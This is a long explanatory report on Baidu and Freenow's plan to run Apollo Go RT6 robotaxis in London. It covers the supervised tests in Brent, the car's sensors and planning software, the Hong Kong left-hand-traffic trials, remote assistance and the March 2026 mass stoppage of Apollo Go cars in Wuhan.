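# Baidu and Freenow's Apollo Go robotaxi in London

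## What was shown in London and who is behind it

On 22 October 2026 the Chinese technology company Baidu, the European taxi app Freenow and Freenow's American owner, Lyft, showed a self-driving car in London. The car was the RT6, an electric vehicle built for ride-hailing and the sixth generation of cars for Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. The companies want to offer Londoners rides through Freenow in 2027 with nobody at the wheel, but they need regulators' approval first and have set no launch date.

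Tessier (2026), in *Baidu teste ses robotaxis à Londres avant 2027*, described a joint unveiling by partners who named 2027 as their goal but gave no start date or full operating terms. EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) reported that an RT6 "appeared" at a demonstration, but did not specify whether it drove in traffic or was parked. The only executive in that account is Danny O'Gorman, Freenow's UK general manager, who may have been speaking on another occasion.

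Freenow and Baidu had been testing RT6 cars in Brent, a borough in west and north-west London, since 28 July, with a trained person in each car ready to take over. The project remained at this supervised testing stage after the demonstration.

### The companies

Baidu, founded in 2000, is best known in China for its search engine. Its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, is the country's largest autonomous ride-hailing operator, according to Electrek's *Baidu’s Apollo Go begins London robotaxi testing with Uber and Lyft*, and had passed 22 million rides by April 2026. It also runs a commercial service without drivers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Dubai gave Apollo Go a permit to test without safety drivers in January 2026, and the Dubai Media Office (2026) announced the commercial launch, with the Dubai Taxi Company, later that year. In London, Baidu still lacks the approvals to test without safety drivers.

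Lyft, based in San Francisco, is Uber's main rival in the United States. It entered Britain by buying the taxi-booking app Freenow in July 2025, for £140m according to City AM's *Lyft bets black cabs and robotaxis can share London’s streets*. It later bought the UK business of Gett, another taxi-booking app.

Freenow is based in Hamburg. People in more than 180 cities across nine European markets use its app to book taxis and minicabs, and to hire cars, e-scooters and bikes. Its chief executive, Thomas Zimmermann, describes it as a platform "with deep roots in the taxi industry". The London plan reflects this, as robotaxis would join the human drivers already on the app in what Lyft calls a hybrid network. Lyft would run the marketplace and daily operations, and Baidu would supply the cars and technical support.

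Baidu also signed an agreement with Uber in 2025, covering thousands of Apollo Go cars in markets outside the United States and mainland China. *Baidu lines up London robotaxi launch via Uber and Lyft partnerships* (Saha, 2025) reported that by December of that year the plan was to offer the cars in London on both the Uber and Freenow apps. Apollo Go began road testing there with both companies in July 2026. News about Apollo Go in London may therefore not involve Freenow. The service could open on Uber's app first, and a count of its cars in the city may include some unconnected to Freenow.

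### What the terms mean

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries paying passengers, who usually book it through an app. By that definition Apollo Go has no robotaxi service in London yet, because nobody pays to ride in the test cars.

Each of those cars carries a safety driver, a trained person who must be ready to take control at any moment. Freenow calls this person a "safety operator". A driverless car has no safety driver aboard, although staff in a control centre may still help it when it gets stuck. The distinction matters when comparing companies' figures, because a safety driver can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. By Baidu's count, its fleets had driven more than 330 million kilometres autonomously by May 2026, of which over 220 million were driverless.

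A driverless car is supposed to work only within its operational design domain, which is the set of places and conditions (streets, speeds, weather) that its developer defines.

On 23 July 2026, Hong Kong's Transport Department gave Apollo Go permission for a driverless trial, which began on 27 July, one day before the Brent tests. Baidu calls it the first fully driverless trial in any market where, as in Britain, the steering wheel is on the right. Apollo Go has also taken its cars to North Lantau, Kowloon East and the south of Hong Kong Island, but the driverless trial covers only Airport Island, where the cars meet roundabouts, give-way junctions and varying traffic. Electrek describes it as "a small, controlled airport route". A regulator's permit area can differ from a developer's design domain, so a car may be able to drive itself in places where it has no permission to. Both limit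 the streets where a passenger can ride without a driver.

The London plan has this ambiguity too. Either a driverless service confined to a few neighbourhoods of Brent or one covering the whole city would fulfil a promise of driverless rides "in London".

Local law distinguishes between taxis and private hire vehicles. A London taxi, or black cab, may pick up people who hail it in the street, while a private hire vehicle, or minicab, may carry only passengers who have booked in advance. Transport for London (TfL) licenses both, and Freenow's app offers both. For passengers, a robotaxi that they can summon only through an app works like a minicab, despite its name. Its legal position is a separate matter, because Parliament has created a new permit for carrying passengers in automated vehicles.

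### From a European agreement to the streets of Brent

Lyft bought Freenow, its European app, in July 2025. The next month it signed a partnership with Baidu to bring Apollo Go to Europe through the app, with Germany and the UK as the first target markets, according to EVwire. The companies aimed to deploy thousands of cars across key European markets.

In December, Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, announced on LinkedIn that the two companies had signed a "definitive agreement" for London over the weekend. Moran (2025) reported the post on 22 December. Risher planned to start testing in the following months, with dozens of vehicles in 2026 if regulators approved, and then to expand to hundreds.

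Some of the coverage made this sound closer to a finished service than it was. The headline of Fowler's article, *Uber and Lyft team up with Baidu to bring fully driverless taxis*, gave 2026 as the year they would reach London. Lyft's Risher had promised tests, and these began on time, seven months after the agreement. But the cars still had safety drivers aboard in October 2026, so the project is late by the headline's date.

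Meanwhile, the British government was preparing a pilot programme for self-driving passenger services. Fortune (2025) reported that companies would be able to run small pilots with passengers from spring 2026, but that any larger rollout would wait until the Automated Vehicles Act took full effect in the second half of 2027. In February, Chan (2026) listed Baidu among the companies that planned to take part, alongside Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. That summer, Baidu and Freenow started something more limited than a passenger pilot.

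Lyft (2026) announced the start of testing on 28 July. The cars would have safety operators and would operate "to start with" within Brent, which has both urban and suburban streets. Lyft also described extensive discussions with TfL and with the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government unit that deals with self-driving vehicles, but did not say that either body had approved a passenger service. Nan Yang, the Baidu vice president in charge of the overseas business, said that testing in so complex a city "validates our technology's maturity". It is too early to conclude that on the first day of a supervised trial, because any validation would have to come from the trial's results.

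Lyft published a survey with the announcement. Freenow had commissioned it from the polling company Censuswide in March 2026, with 3,001 respondents. Of the Londoners asked, 58% said they would be likely to try an autonomous vehicle, and 48% said they had never ridden in one. The second figure is surprisingly low, because it implies that as many as 52% had ridden in one or were not sure, six months before Uber and the British company Wayve launched the UK's first autonomous rides in September 2026 (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). Some respondents may have taken such a ride abroad or in an earlier trial, but it seems more likely that many counted ordinary cars with driver assistance as autonomous vehicles. In that case, the 58% is weaker evidence of demand for robotaxis than Lyft suggests.

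In early September, The Irish Times (2026) reported that Waymo was testing in London without passengers and that Baidu and Freenow had "similar early tests under way". The October demonstration came twelve weeks after the first test drives.

### How the promises have changed

In December 2025, Risher gave figures of dozens of cars in 2026 and hundreds afterwards. According to EconoTimes, O'Gorman could not give a settled number in October 2026, but the talks so far pointed to perhaps tens of cars within one or two years.

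"Dozens" and "tens" are about the same quantity, but the dates have changed. Risher gave his number for 2026, while O'Gorman's period runs to the autumn of 2027 or even 2028, and he is not reported to have mentioned hundreds. The plan appears to have slipped by a year or more.

Risher's and O'Gorman's statements may not conflict, since Risher may have been counting test cars and O'Gorman the cars of a later passenger service. TaxiPoint's *Lyft plan to launch ‘dozens’ of autonomous vehicles on Freenow platform* is consistent with this, as it presented the December number as part of testing. It is still unclear whether Lyft has kept the first half of its promise. Lyft gave no fleet number when it announced the tests, though it would have had good reason to do so if it had just met a public target. O'Gorman's remark is also weak evidence that the plan has shrunk, because it is paraphrased in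 one short article and indicates only that the number is undecided.

On either reading, Freenow's UK manager was talking about a small fleet. A few dozen cars could provide a real driverless service in a limited part of London, but most app users would still get a human driver.

The promise about drivers, by contrast, became more demanding. In July Lyft said that Freenow and Apollo Go would "welcome public riders in these vehicles starting in 2027", but it did not say that the safety operators would be gone by then. UKTN's *Lyft's Freenow and Baidu begin AV testing in London* (2026) treated the tests as a step towards a commercial driverless service. By October the companies' stated goal was to run cars without onboard drivers during 2027. *Kmalu začetek v Londonu?*, an article on the Slovenian news site Siol, likewise reported that they would drop the safety driver in the coming year and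 planned a commercial service for 2027.

A robotaxi company can remove the driver before or after it opens the service to the public. Uber and Wayve opened to the public first, and Lewis noted that their cars still have drivers on board. Apollo Go's Hong Kong trial began with the driver's seat empty. In London, Freenow and Baidu have so far done neither. They could keep the July promise with a safety operator in every car, but the October goal requires permission to run without one. If the timetable for the Automated Vehicles Act holds, the full legal framework for a large rollout will not be in place until the second half of their target year.

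## The RT6 car and how it drives itself

Baidu designed the RT6 as a robotaxi from the start, whereas it made its earlier self-driving cars by converting other manufacturers' models. It unveiled the RT6 in July 2022. Most available specifications date from that launch, but the production car differs from the 2022 design, and Baidu has published less about it.

### Sensors, backups and cabin

The RT6 has 38 sensors, including eight lidars and 12 cameras, according to *Baidu Unveils Next-Gen Autonomous Vehicle*, YCharts' copy of Baidu's launch announcement. The others are six radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles. Yu and Xiao Pangzi (2022) reported in *This time, Baidu won* that four lidars on the roof scan all the way around the car, while the other four, on the body, cover its blind spots.

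A self-driving car usually has several kinds of sensor because each has its own weaknesses. Lidar measures distance precisely, by day or night, by timing the return of laser pulses. But it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, and standing water can reflect its beams away, leaving gaps in its picture of a wet road. Cameras pick up colours, brake lights and the words on signs, but they measure distance only indirectly, and darkness or low sun can ruin the image. Radar measures the speed of moving objects directly and works through fog and rain, but its picture is coarse. Ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres and are useful mainly for parking.

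The cars in Brent may carry fewer sensors than the 2022 design, which had eight lidars. *Apollo World* (Ban, Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a Baidu paper about a new driving simulator, describes four lidars, six ordinary cameras and four fisheye cameras. Each lidar covers 120 degrees and overlaps each of its neighbours by about 30, so losing one would leave a gap of roughly 60 degrees in lidar coverage, which the cameras would have to fill. The paper does not name the RT6 or list any radar, so it may describe the production RT6, a selection of its sensors or a newer car. Baidu is certainly changing the hardware. The lidar maker RoboSense (2026) announced in March that it would supply the next generation of Apollo Go cars.

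The 2022 car had two computing units with a stated capacity of up to 1,200 trillion operations a second. The second unit is partly a spare. If the brake assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can press harder on the pedal. A driverless car needs a second braking system that works by itself, as well as backup steering and electrical power. Yu and Xiao Pangzi counted seven such duplicated systems, including the sensors and the 5G connection. Baidu Apollo's *Apollo Automotive Robot*, the company's page on the sixth-generation system, now lists ten, with additions including positioning and cooling. Some of the increase may come from finer counting. Baidu Apollo gives no failure rates, so the number of backups doesn't show how reliable the car is.

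Neither Baidu Apollo nor Yu and Xiao Pangzi give the RT6's battery capacity, so it is unclear how long the car could work in London between charges.

Baidu launched the RT6 with a detachable steering wheel and suggested that operators could remove it to make room for extra seats, vending machines, desks or games consoles. The National (2022) reported that Chinese rules at the time did not allow self-driving cars on the road without a steering wheel. When the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith rode in sixth-generation cars in Wuhan in early 2025, they still had the wheel, under a cover. In *Comparing Robotaxis*, Smith described room for one passenger in front and two in separate rear seats, with a sliding rear door and ordinary mirrors. All the lidars appeared to be solid-state, without the spinning sensor of the previous generation.

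Baidu put the cost of the RT6 at 250,000 yuan in 2022. By May 2024 it was about 200,000 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Baidu Apollo launches Apollo ADFM large model, sixth-gen unmanned Robotaxi* (2024). Both figures are for China, and a car for London would also need shipping, adaptation and British approval.

### From sensor data to steering

Baidu released much of its earlier driving software as an open-source platform, also called Apollo, so outsiders know in detail how that version works. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) divides the software into seven parts. Suppose a car running it comes up behind a parked van that half blocks its lane, while another car is coming the other way.

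The routing software has already chosen the streets to the destination. Localisation software works out the car's position on a high-definition map, a stored model of the road with its lanes and traffic signs. Perception software combines data from the cameras, lidars and radar to find the van and the oncoming car, and prediction software estimates where each will go. *Moving Forward* (2024), which covers the ninth release of Apollo, lists several neural networks that make these predictions. Planning software chooses a path and a speed for the robotaxi, and control software turns the plan into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes.

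The choice between passing the van and waiting behind it belongs to the planning software. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, explained how Baidu's planner made such choices at the time. It describes every position by two numbers, the distance along the lane and the offset to one side. It then compares possible paths by giving each a cost:

total cost = smoothness cost + obstacle cost + lane cost

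The smoothness penalty rises with sharper steering, and the lane penalty rises as the car moves away from the middle of its lane. The obstacle penalty is zero while the car keeps well clear of the van. It grows as the gap narrows and becomes very large below a minimum clearance, which in effect rules the path out. The planner picks the path with the lowest total penalty and smooths it.

The planner chooses the speed separately, on a graph of distance against time. If the prediction software expects another vehicle to cut in 40 metres ahead in two seconds, that vehicle blocks out an area of the graph, and the planner has to draw a line around it. A line above the area means the car goes first, and a line below it means the car gives way. The planner treats decisions to yield or overtake as negotiable, but traffic rules as fixed limits.

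Path and speed depend on each other, so the planner alternates between planning each. Fan and colleagues gave the example of two cars approaching each other at 10 metres a second, or about 22 mph. They will meet 40 metres along the road, so the first plan moves the robotaxi aside there. The speed step then slows the car to 5 metres a second for a comfortable pass. At that speed it will meet the oncoming car after only 30 metres, so the planner moves the swerve to that point and lets the car speed up afterwards. The planner looked at least eight seconds or 200 metres ahead and produced a plan in less than a tenth of a second on average.

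Later open-source versions added another layer, made up of 14 types of situation that *SafePlanner* (2026) calls scenes, such as following a lane or making an emergency stop. The software picks one scene in every cycle and works through its stages, which may include stopping or creeping forward. Engineers can trace the car's behaviour fairly easily by looking up which scene was active when something went wrong, but the software has more difficulty with a street that fits none of the 14.

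### What Baidu has disclosed about the current software

The open-source planner is a poor guide to the software in the Brent cars. In May 2024 Baidu introduced the Apollo Autonomous Driving Foundation Model (ADFM), a large AI model that it put into the sixth-generation fleet. Baidu describes ADFM as the first such model to support Level 4 driving, in which a car drives itself under certain conditions without relying on a person to take over. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a publication of the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), reported that Apollo Go had rebuilt its software around vision-based models.

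In a short description of ADFM, Baidu Apollo says the system perceives its surroundings with cameras and lidar. Recordings of human driving help it produce more natural paths, and a model that connects images with language helps it understand city streets and avoid detours. This suggests that the car now learns from examples much of what engineers once wrote as rules and formulas for scoring possible paths. Baidu Apollo does not explain there how the car applies traffic law, or what happens if the learned model proposes something illegal.

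The simulator in *Apollo World* runs the same software that Baidu has installed in its robotaxis. The software takes in camera images, lidar data and navigation guidance, and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. It could be a single neural network or a chain of separate programs. Radar is not among the inputs, which could mean that the current software can drive without it or that the simulator leaves it out.

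A developer can keep such details secret and still build a good driving system. But outsiders have to judge how the RT6 will cope with London from its behaviour on the road, from regulators who may see more, and from general limits that apply to any car.

### Stopping for a pedestrian at 20 mph

Braking is one such limit, and it matters in London because people may legally cross almost anywhere. Steven McNamara of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association told Chan that it was practically impossible to drive in the city without someone walking in front of the car.

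Before its brakes act, a car travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the reaction time. Its braking distance is then v² ÷ 2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 20 mph, v is about 9 metres per second. The table assumes firm braking, with a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one.

| Reaction time | Road | Before braking | While braking | Total |
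|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Dry | 0.9 m | 6.2 m | 7.1 m |
| 0.3 seconds | Dry | 2.7 m | 6.2 m | 8.9 m |
| 1 second | Dry | 9.0 m | 6.2 m | 15.2 m |
| 0.1 seconds | Wet | 0.9 m | 10.1 m | 11.0 m |

The 0.1-second reaction time is Fan and colleagues' figure for Baidu's system in an emergency. Their figure for a normal human driver is 0.3 seconds, which is very quick for someone who is not expecting to brake, so the table also includes a reaction time of one second.

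If a pedestrian steps out eight metres ahead on a dry road, the car with the fastest reaction stops with about a metre to spare. A car that takes 0.3 seconds to react hits the pedestrian at about 8 mph. A driver who takes a second to react hits the pedestrian at 20 mph, before starting to brake.

The RT6 may not react as quickly as the first row indicates. Fan and colleagues were writing about a 2018 planner, and the sensors also need time to register the pedestrian and the brakes need time to build up force. The sensors in *Apollo World* record ten frames a second. If the driving software works at the same rate, up to 0.1 seconds can pass before the pedestrian appears in the data, and the software may need several frames to identify a person reliably. So 0.3 seconds seems a more cautious assumption than 0.1.

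A quick reaction also has limited value. If a child runs out from behind a van five metres ahead, a car at 20 mph will hit the child even if it reacts instantly, because braking alone takes 6.2 metres. The car can avoid this only if it is already going more slowly. At 15 mph, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, it would stop in about 4.1 metres. A good driver slows down beside a row of parked vans even without having seen anyone, and the software has to do the same. Baidu's simulator includes such encounters, with cars and two-wheelers that emerge suddenly in front of the robotaxi. But a car that slows for every parked van in Brent will be slow almost everywhere, so the software also has to judge which ones to slow down for.

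### Driving on the left

Most of Apollo Go's experience comes from places where traffic keeps to the right, so its cars must adapt to driving on the left in London. Part of the adaptation is simple geometry. In the 2018 planner, moving to the other side of the road means changing the sign of a number. The cameras and lidars described in *Apollo World* cover both sides of the car, so they should need little rearranging.

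On British roads, a safety driver sitting on the right can see past parked vehicles more easily because that seat is nearer the middle of the road. UKTN does not specify which side the steering wheel is on in the Brent cars. Once nobody is driving, the wheel's position won't affect how the software drives, but passengers will still need to get out on the left, next to the pavement.

Britain's traffic rules are only partly a mirror image of China's. A turn across oncoming traffic is one of the hardest ordinary manoeuvres in both countries, but it is a left turn in China and a right turn in Britain. The "unprotected right turn" that *SafePlanner* gives as an example of an Apollo scene is therefore a different problem in London than in Beijing. Some Chinese rules have no British counterpart. Drivers in mainland China, for example, may generally turn right at a red light if the way is clear.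 A car programmed to mirror that rule would turn left on red in London, which is illegal.

Baidu also needs a map of London that records the direction of each lane, where cars must stop and which turns the law allows. The map helps a car prepare for a junction before its sensors can detect it, but roadworks can make the map wrong overnight. Uber's partner Wayve relies on an AI model trained on driving data instead of high-definition maps. *Apollo World* still uses high-definition maps to rebuild streets in its simulator, and Baidu Apollo lists high-precision positioning among the car's duplicated systems. Baidu therefore probably depends on detailed maps more than Wayve does, but it is unclear how much the newest cars need them.

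Training data may be the largest difference. By the end of May 2026, Apollo Go had driven over 240,000 kilometres in Hong Kong, where traffic also keeps to the left, according to *香港運輸署批准機場島進行無人駕駛測試* (譚, 2026). That is less than a thousandth of the worldwide total Baidu reported for the same month, 330 million kilometres. The total had passed 390 million by October, across 30 cities. A model trained equally on all these kilometres would have very little data from driving on the left.

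Baidu trained the simulated road users in *Apollo World* on about 712 million ordinary frames from its global operations and another 504 million tagged for interactions, including roundabouts and merges. It made less common behaviour appear more often in training, and it could do the same with left-hand traffic.

Simulation can also help make up for the shortage. *Apollo World* generates artificial camera and lidar data for streets where the traffic responds to the car. If the robotaxi brakes, the simulated driver behind it brakes too, which wouldn't happen in a replayed recording. Baidu used it to simulate complete trips from a hotel near Hong Kong's airport to four destinations, in traffic ranging from light to heavy. Its stated purpose is to reduce testing on real roads and to test the software in new cities before the cars arrive, so London is an obvious place to use it.

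A simulation of London would be only as accurate as its simulated road users. In a test with dense traffic, simulated road users collided with the robotaxi in 2.1% of cases at their most conservative setting and 15.6% at their most aggressive. Baidu picked these cases for their difficulty, so the rates don't predict how often the robotaxi would crash. They show that the result depends heavily on how aggressive the other drivers are, and Baidu would need enough data from London to set this correctly. According to the paper, nobody has yet built a reliable way to score the driving software in such a simulator. When two vehicles collide, it can be hard to tell whether the robotaxi drove badly or the simulated driver did something no real person would.

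### The trial in Hong Kong

Baidu's best evidence that its cars can drive on the left comes from Hong Kong. The city was Apollo Go's first market with right-hand-drive cars, according to ArenaEV's *Baidu's Apollo Go starts testing robotaxis in London with Freenow by Lyft*. It gave the company a pilot licence in November 2024.

Hong Kong then relaxed its limits one at a time. China Daily (2026) reported in January that test speeds had risen gradually to as much as 50 km/h (31 mph). From late February, the Hong Kong Transport Department let 20 cars run at once on Airport Island, up from ten, and eight in the nearby new town of Tung Chung, up from three. The Airport Island trial already carried passengers, with a backup operator in each car. The department also added operators in a control centre, to prepare for eventually removing the operators from the cars.

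On 13 July Baidu demonstrated a seven-minute route on Lantau, the island next to the airport. *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests as Baidu expands trials* (Lam, 2026) reports that the operator had to take the wheel when the car left the approved zone. The licence required this, so the takeover did not indicate a software failure.

Ten days later the city approved driverless tests on Airport Island. The Hong Kong Transport Department's *TD approves expansion of autonomous vehicles trial in North Lantau* explains that officials had examined test reports, inspected the site several times and found no abnormalities. They judged that the remote trials met their requirements for "safety, stability, accuracy and smoothness", but the announcement gives no figures for any of the four. Each driverless car must carry a label announcing the test. Remote operators still monitor the cars, as the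 transport commissioner, Winnie Tse, explained in TVB News' *Fully driverless auto vehicle trials on Airport Island* (2026).

The permit was for testing, and an ordinary passenger service is a further step. On 4 September, Hong Kong officials visited Baidu in Beijing and rode in an RT6. The transport secretary, Mable Chan, hoped the driverless cars on Airport Island would soon carry passengers, according to Lawton (2026) in *陳美寶北京試乘蘿蔔快跑 RT6 冀機場島無人車早日載客*.

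Baidu told Global Times that technical validation in Hong Kong would allow "rapid replication" in overseas markets such as London (*World's first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system*, 2026). Some of this work should transfer, because the cars have had to keep left, give way at roundabouts and turn right across oncoming traffic, and a limit of 50 km/h is high enough for London's 20 and 30 mph streets.

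Zhang Xinyu, who heads a Hong Kong smart-transport association, pointed out that the world's leading developers all come from countries where cars have the steering wheel on the left, so they have to readapt. He thought the year and a half of trials had probably overcome this difficulty, 譚 (2026) reported in *車內無司機*. The same article lists the city's dense roads, complex junctions and varied encounters with pedestrians as continuing demands on the software.

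Airport Island is a poor test of demands of that sort. Kowloon is a better comparison with London. Four sixth-generation Apollo Go cars began testing there on 19 August, between two busy railway stations. They had backup operators on board and at first carried no passengers, according to 譚 (2026), in *港鐵西九龍“鐵空聯運”自動車測試啟動*. Baidu's Hong Kong programme was therefore at about the same stage in crowded streets as its tests in Brent.

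Hong Kong took 20 months to go from the first licence to the first driverless test, which was on one of its easiest sites. At the same pace, counting from the first drives in Brent on 28 July 2026, London's safety driver would leave the car in March 2028. Baidu and Freenow have at most 17 months from those first drives to meet the 2027 target.

Baidu might reply that Hong Kong was bound to be the slowest because it was the first city with left-hand traffic. When Baidu launched ADFM, its vice president Wang Yunpeng said the model made it possible to start driverless operations in a new city within six months, according to Yicai's *Baidu's Apollo Launches World's First Foundation Model Supporting L4 Autonomous Driving* (2024). In London that would mean the end of January 2027. But ADFM was already available when Hong Kong issued its first licence, and the city still took more than three times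 as long. Much of that delay was probably due to cautious regulators, which London also has.

### Three difficult situations in London

The Hong Kong experience probably helps most at roundabouts. A car joining a British roundabout gives way to traffic from the right, which circulates clockwise. The hard part is predicting which vehicles will leave before they reach the car's entry. Indicators help, but drivers forget them or signal late, so the software also has to use each vehicle's speed, lane and direction.

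If the robotaxi needs four seconds to pull out and get up to speed, a vehicle circulating at 20 mph will travel 36 metres in that time, more than the width of many small roundabouts. The software therefore has to predict what vehicles that have not yet entered will do. If it waits until all of them are certain to be out of the way, it may wait a long time at rush hour. Fan and colleagues called this the conflict between safety and "passability", and noted that strict rules improve safety but reduce passability.

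Apollo Go's cars have tended to drive cautiously. Smith found that in Wuhan they hesitated where many people would have gone, and left gaps that other drivers moved into. On a congested motorway, his car got stuck between two streams of merging traffic until, he suspected, a remote driver freed it. He also saw the cars manage a complex merge among pedestrians and motorcyclists, share a narrow lane with cyclists and deal with officers directing traffic. He took too few rides to establish how often the cars struggle or do well in difficult traffic.

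Bus lanes require less prediction and more knowledge of the rules. In London they start and stop along a road, and many apply only at certain hours. The software has to match the sign to the right lane, read or look up the hours and check the time. It also has to account for the type of vehicle, since black cabs may use most of London's bus lanes and minicabs generally may not. Whether a robotaxi could use them would depend on how the authorities classify it.

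Suppose a delivery van stops in the only lane open to the robotaxi. Many human drivers would use the empty bus lane for a few metres to get past, even if the sign forbids it. A planner that treats traffic rules as fixed limits, as Baidu's did in 2018, would wait behind the van. Baidu has not explained how its current software weighs the rule against the blocked road. The car must also notice where the bus lane ends, because a bus may pull out in front of it there while other drivers move in behind.

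The narrow two-way street is the hardest of the three. An RT6 is 1.87 metres wide, so two of them need about 4.6 metres to pass each other with 30 centimetres between them and on either side. Parked cars often leave much less than that. One of the drivers then has to give way, and there is usually no sign showing which.

The software first has to measure the gap and find the nearest space to pull into, such as a driveway or a break in the parked cars. It then has to work out what the other driver intends. A car that slows and drifts towards the kerb is probably giving way. Flashing headlights usually mean "come through", but some drivers flash them to mean that they are coming through themselves. The robotaxi also has to make its own intention clear, and it can confuse other drivers if it edges forward, stops and edges forward again.

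The simulator's traffic model in *Apollo World* misplaces road users by an average of 1.5 metres when it predicts four seconds ahead, even though it can use a goal position for each of them. The car may not use the same model. But on a street where two cars fit with 30 centimetres to spare, an error of 1.5 metres is enough to make the car block the road instead of passing, so it has to go slowly and keep correcting its prediction.

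Sometimes both drivers go ahead and one has to reverse. The planner that Fan and colleagues described in 2018 did not let the car reverse in normal driving, only when parking or in other specified situations. Baidu may well have changed this since.

In a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, cab driver Phil Farrelly said he turned into a traffic jam near Tower Bridge around late August. Two automated cars had met face to face on a one-lane road, he said, and neither could get out until the safety drivers took over. The article does not name the operator. Apollo Go is not the most likely candidate, since its tests had started only weeks before in Brent, on the other side of central London. Farrelly is also the only source for the story, and his trade competes with robotaxis.

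It is still believable, because two cautious cars can create a problem that one would not. A human driver who meets a hesitant robotaxi will often reverse or push through. If both cars run software that waits for the other to move, both can get stuck. Developers can prevent this, for instance by having the car nearer to a passing place reverse, but cars from different companies would need compatible rules. Near Tower Bridge, people at the wheel ended the standoff. With nobody aboard, one of the cars would have had to back up by itself or wait for help from a control centre.

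## Remote help and what happens when the cars stop

A stuck test car in Brent is a minor nuisance because the safety driver can drive it away. A stuck driverless car needs help from a control centre over a mobile connection.

Remote help usually starts when the car's software detects something it cannot handle, such as a lorry blocking the only lane or a faulty sensor. The car slows or stops and sends a request to the control centre. Someone there looks at the car's camera images, then either advises the software or drives the car until the software can take over again.

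### Advice and remote driving

An adviser might confirm that a lorry is parked and that the car may go around it. The software still steers, chooses the speed and brakes for pedestrians. Waymo describes its own remote help this way, according to Smith.

Baidu uses remote driving. Its staff in Wuhan could steer, brake and accelerate using controls like those of a car. Smith suspected that they drove parts of his trips, because the car sometimes became more assertive while its steering wheel moved more gradually. Mobile World Live's *Apollo Go robotaxis give travel experiences a lift* describes remote safety officers who can take control at any moment.

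A remote driver can rescue a car that advice alone would not free, for example by reversing it out of a narrow street. But remote driving depends much more on the connection than advice does. If the camera images and the driver's commands together take 0.2 seconds to travel, a car moving at 20 mph covers 1.8 metres in that time, not counting the driver's reaction time. Advice can arrive a second late without much harm, since the software is still driving. A remote-driving link also needs stronger protection against intruders, who might use it to send their own commands.

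Baidu Apollo describes a system that monitors the remote driver's cockpit, the network and the car, and responds according to how serious a fault is. A remote driver can pick one car from a screen showing several, or take continuous control of a single car. When many cars need help at once, a cloud service distributes their requests among the free cockpits. Baidu Apollo does not give the number of cockpits.

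It is also unclear how many cars each person oversees. Baidu said in an announcement carried by PR Newswire (2020) that its remote drivers each had more than 1,000 hours of training, and that it expected one person to manage several cars because the software would rarely need help. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis, as well as emergency plans and regular drills. Baidu may employ more people than the minimum, and the guidelines do not apply in London.

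### Fifty cars and three staff

Suppose 50 driverless cars were working in London and each needed help once every two hours, for two minutes at a time. The control centre would receive 25 requests an hour, or 50 minutes of work. That would keep an average of 0.83 staff busy, so three people on duty would seem more than enough.

If all 50 cars needed help at once, they would take up 100 minutes of staff time. Three people would clear the queue in about 33 minutes, and the average car would wait about 16 minutes for help, possibly in a traffic lane. Clearing the queue in four minutes would take 25 people, or 30 times the average demand. With the Chinese minimum of one person to three cars, the centre would have 17 staff, who would clear the queue in about six minutes.

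A power cut, a flood or a bad software update can affect every car at once, so the number of staff an operator needs depends more on simultaneous faults than on average demand.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that staff can connect to the cars remotely. If the connection has failed, more people in the control centre won't help, and someone has to travel to each car. If each of five crews took 20 minutes per car, including the journey, they would need three hours and 20 minutes to deal with all 50.

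### What a car should do without a connection

Apollo Go and Waymo both classify their systems as Level 4, so their cars should be able to end a trip safely by themselves. Engineers call this safe end state a "minimal risk condition". Smith explains that the standard example has always been a stop on the hard shoulder or somewhere else out of traffic, but that the concept has become badly confused. On a loose reading, a car that stops in the middle of a fast road has also reached a minimal risk condition, even though a lorry may then hit it.

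Smith did not know what an Apollo car would do if its remote driver failed to act. He argued that Level 3 would be the more appropriate classification if the car could be left in an unreasonably dangerous position while it waited. A Level 3 car relies on a person to take over when prompted.

The RT6 is designed with a backup for its 5G connection, which helps if one modem breaks but not if both modems connect to a server that has failed. The car's other duplicated systems also protect it against its own faults but do little about a fault that the whole fleet shares.

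### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, where Baidu ran its largest driverless service. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and traffic and transport officials went out with Apollo Go staff. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that a traffic police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. A later commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), put it at 80 to 100, on main roads including two of the city's ring roads.

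A passenger named Lu was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped, with large trucks speeding past on both sides. The car disconnected his repeated calls to the number on its rear screen, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that after about 30 minutes an automated message gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors but thought the traffic made it too dangerous to get out. His journey, normally about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

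Lu told Wang that the car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system had responded. So the car could apparently still move. Either its connection had come back by then or it had been able to pull over all along.

Other passengers had an easier time. One, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), saw a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, waited ten minutes and then pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, offered a refund and let the passenger get out. Police reported no injuries, although Wang mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind.

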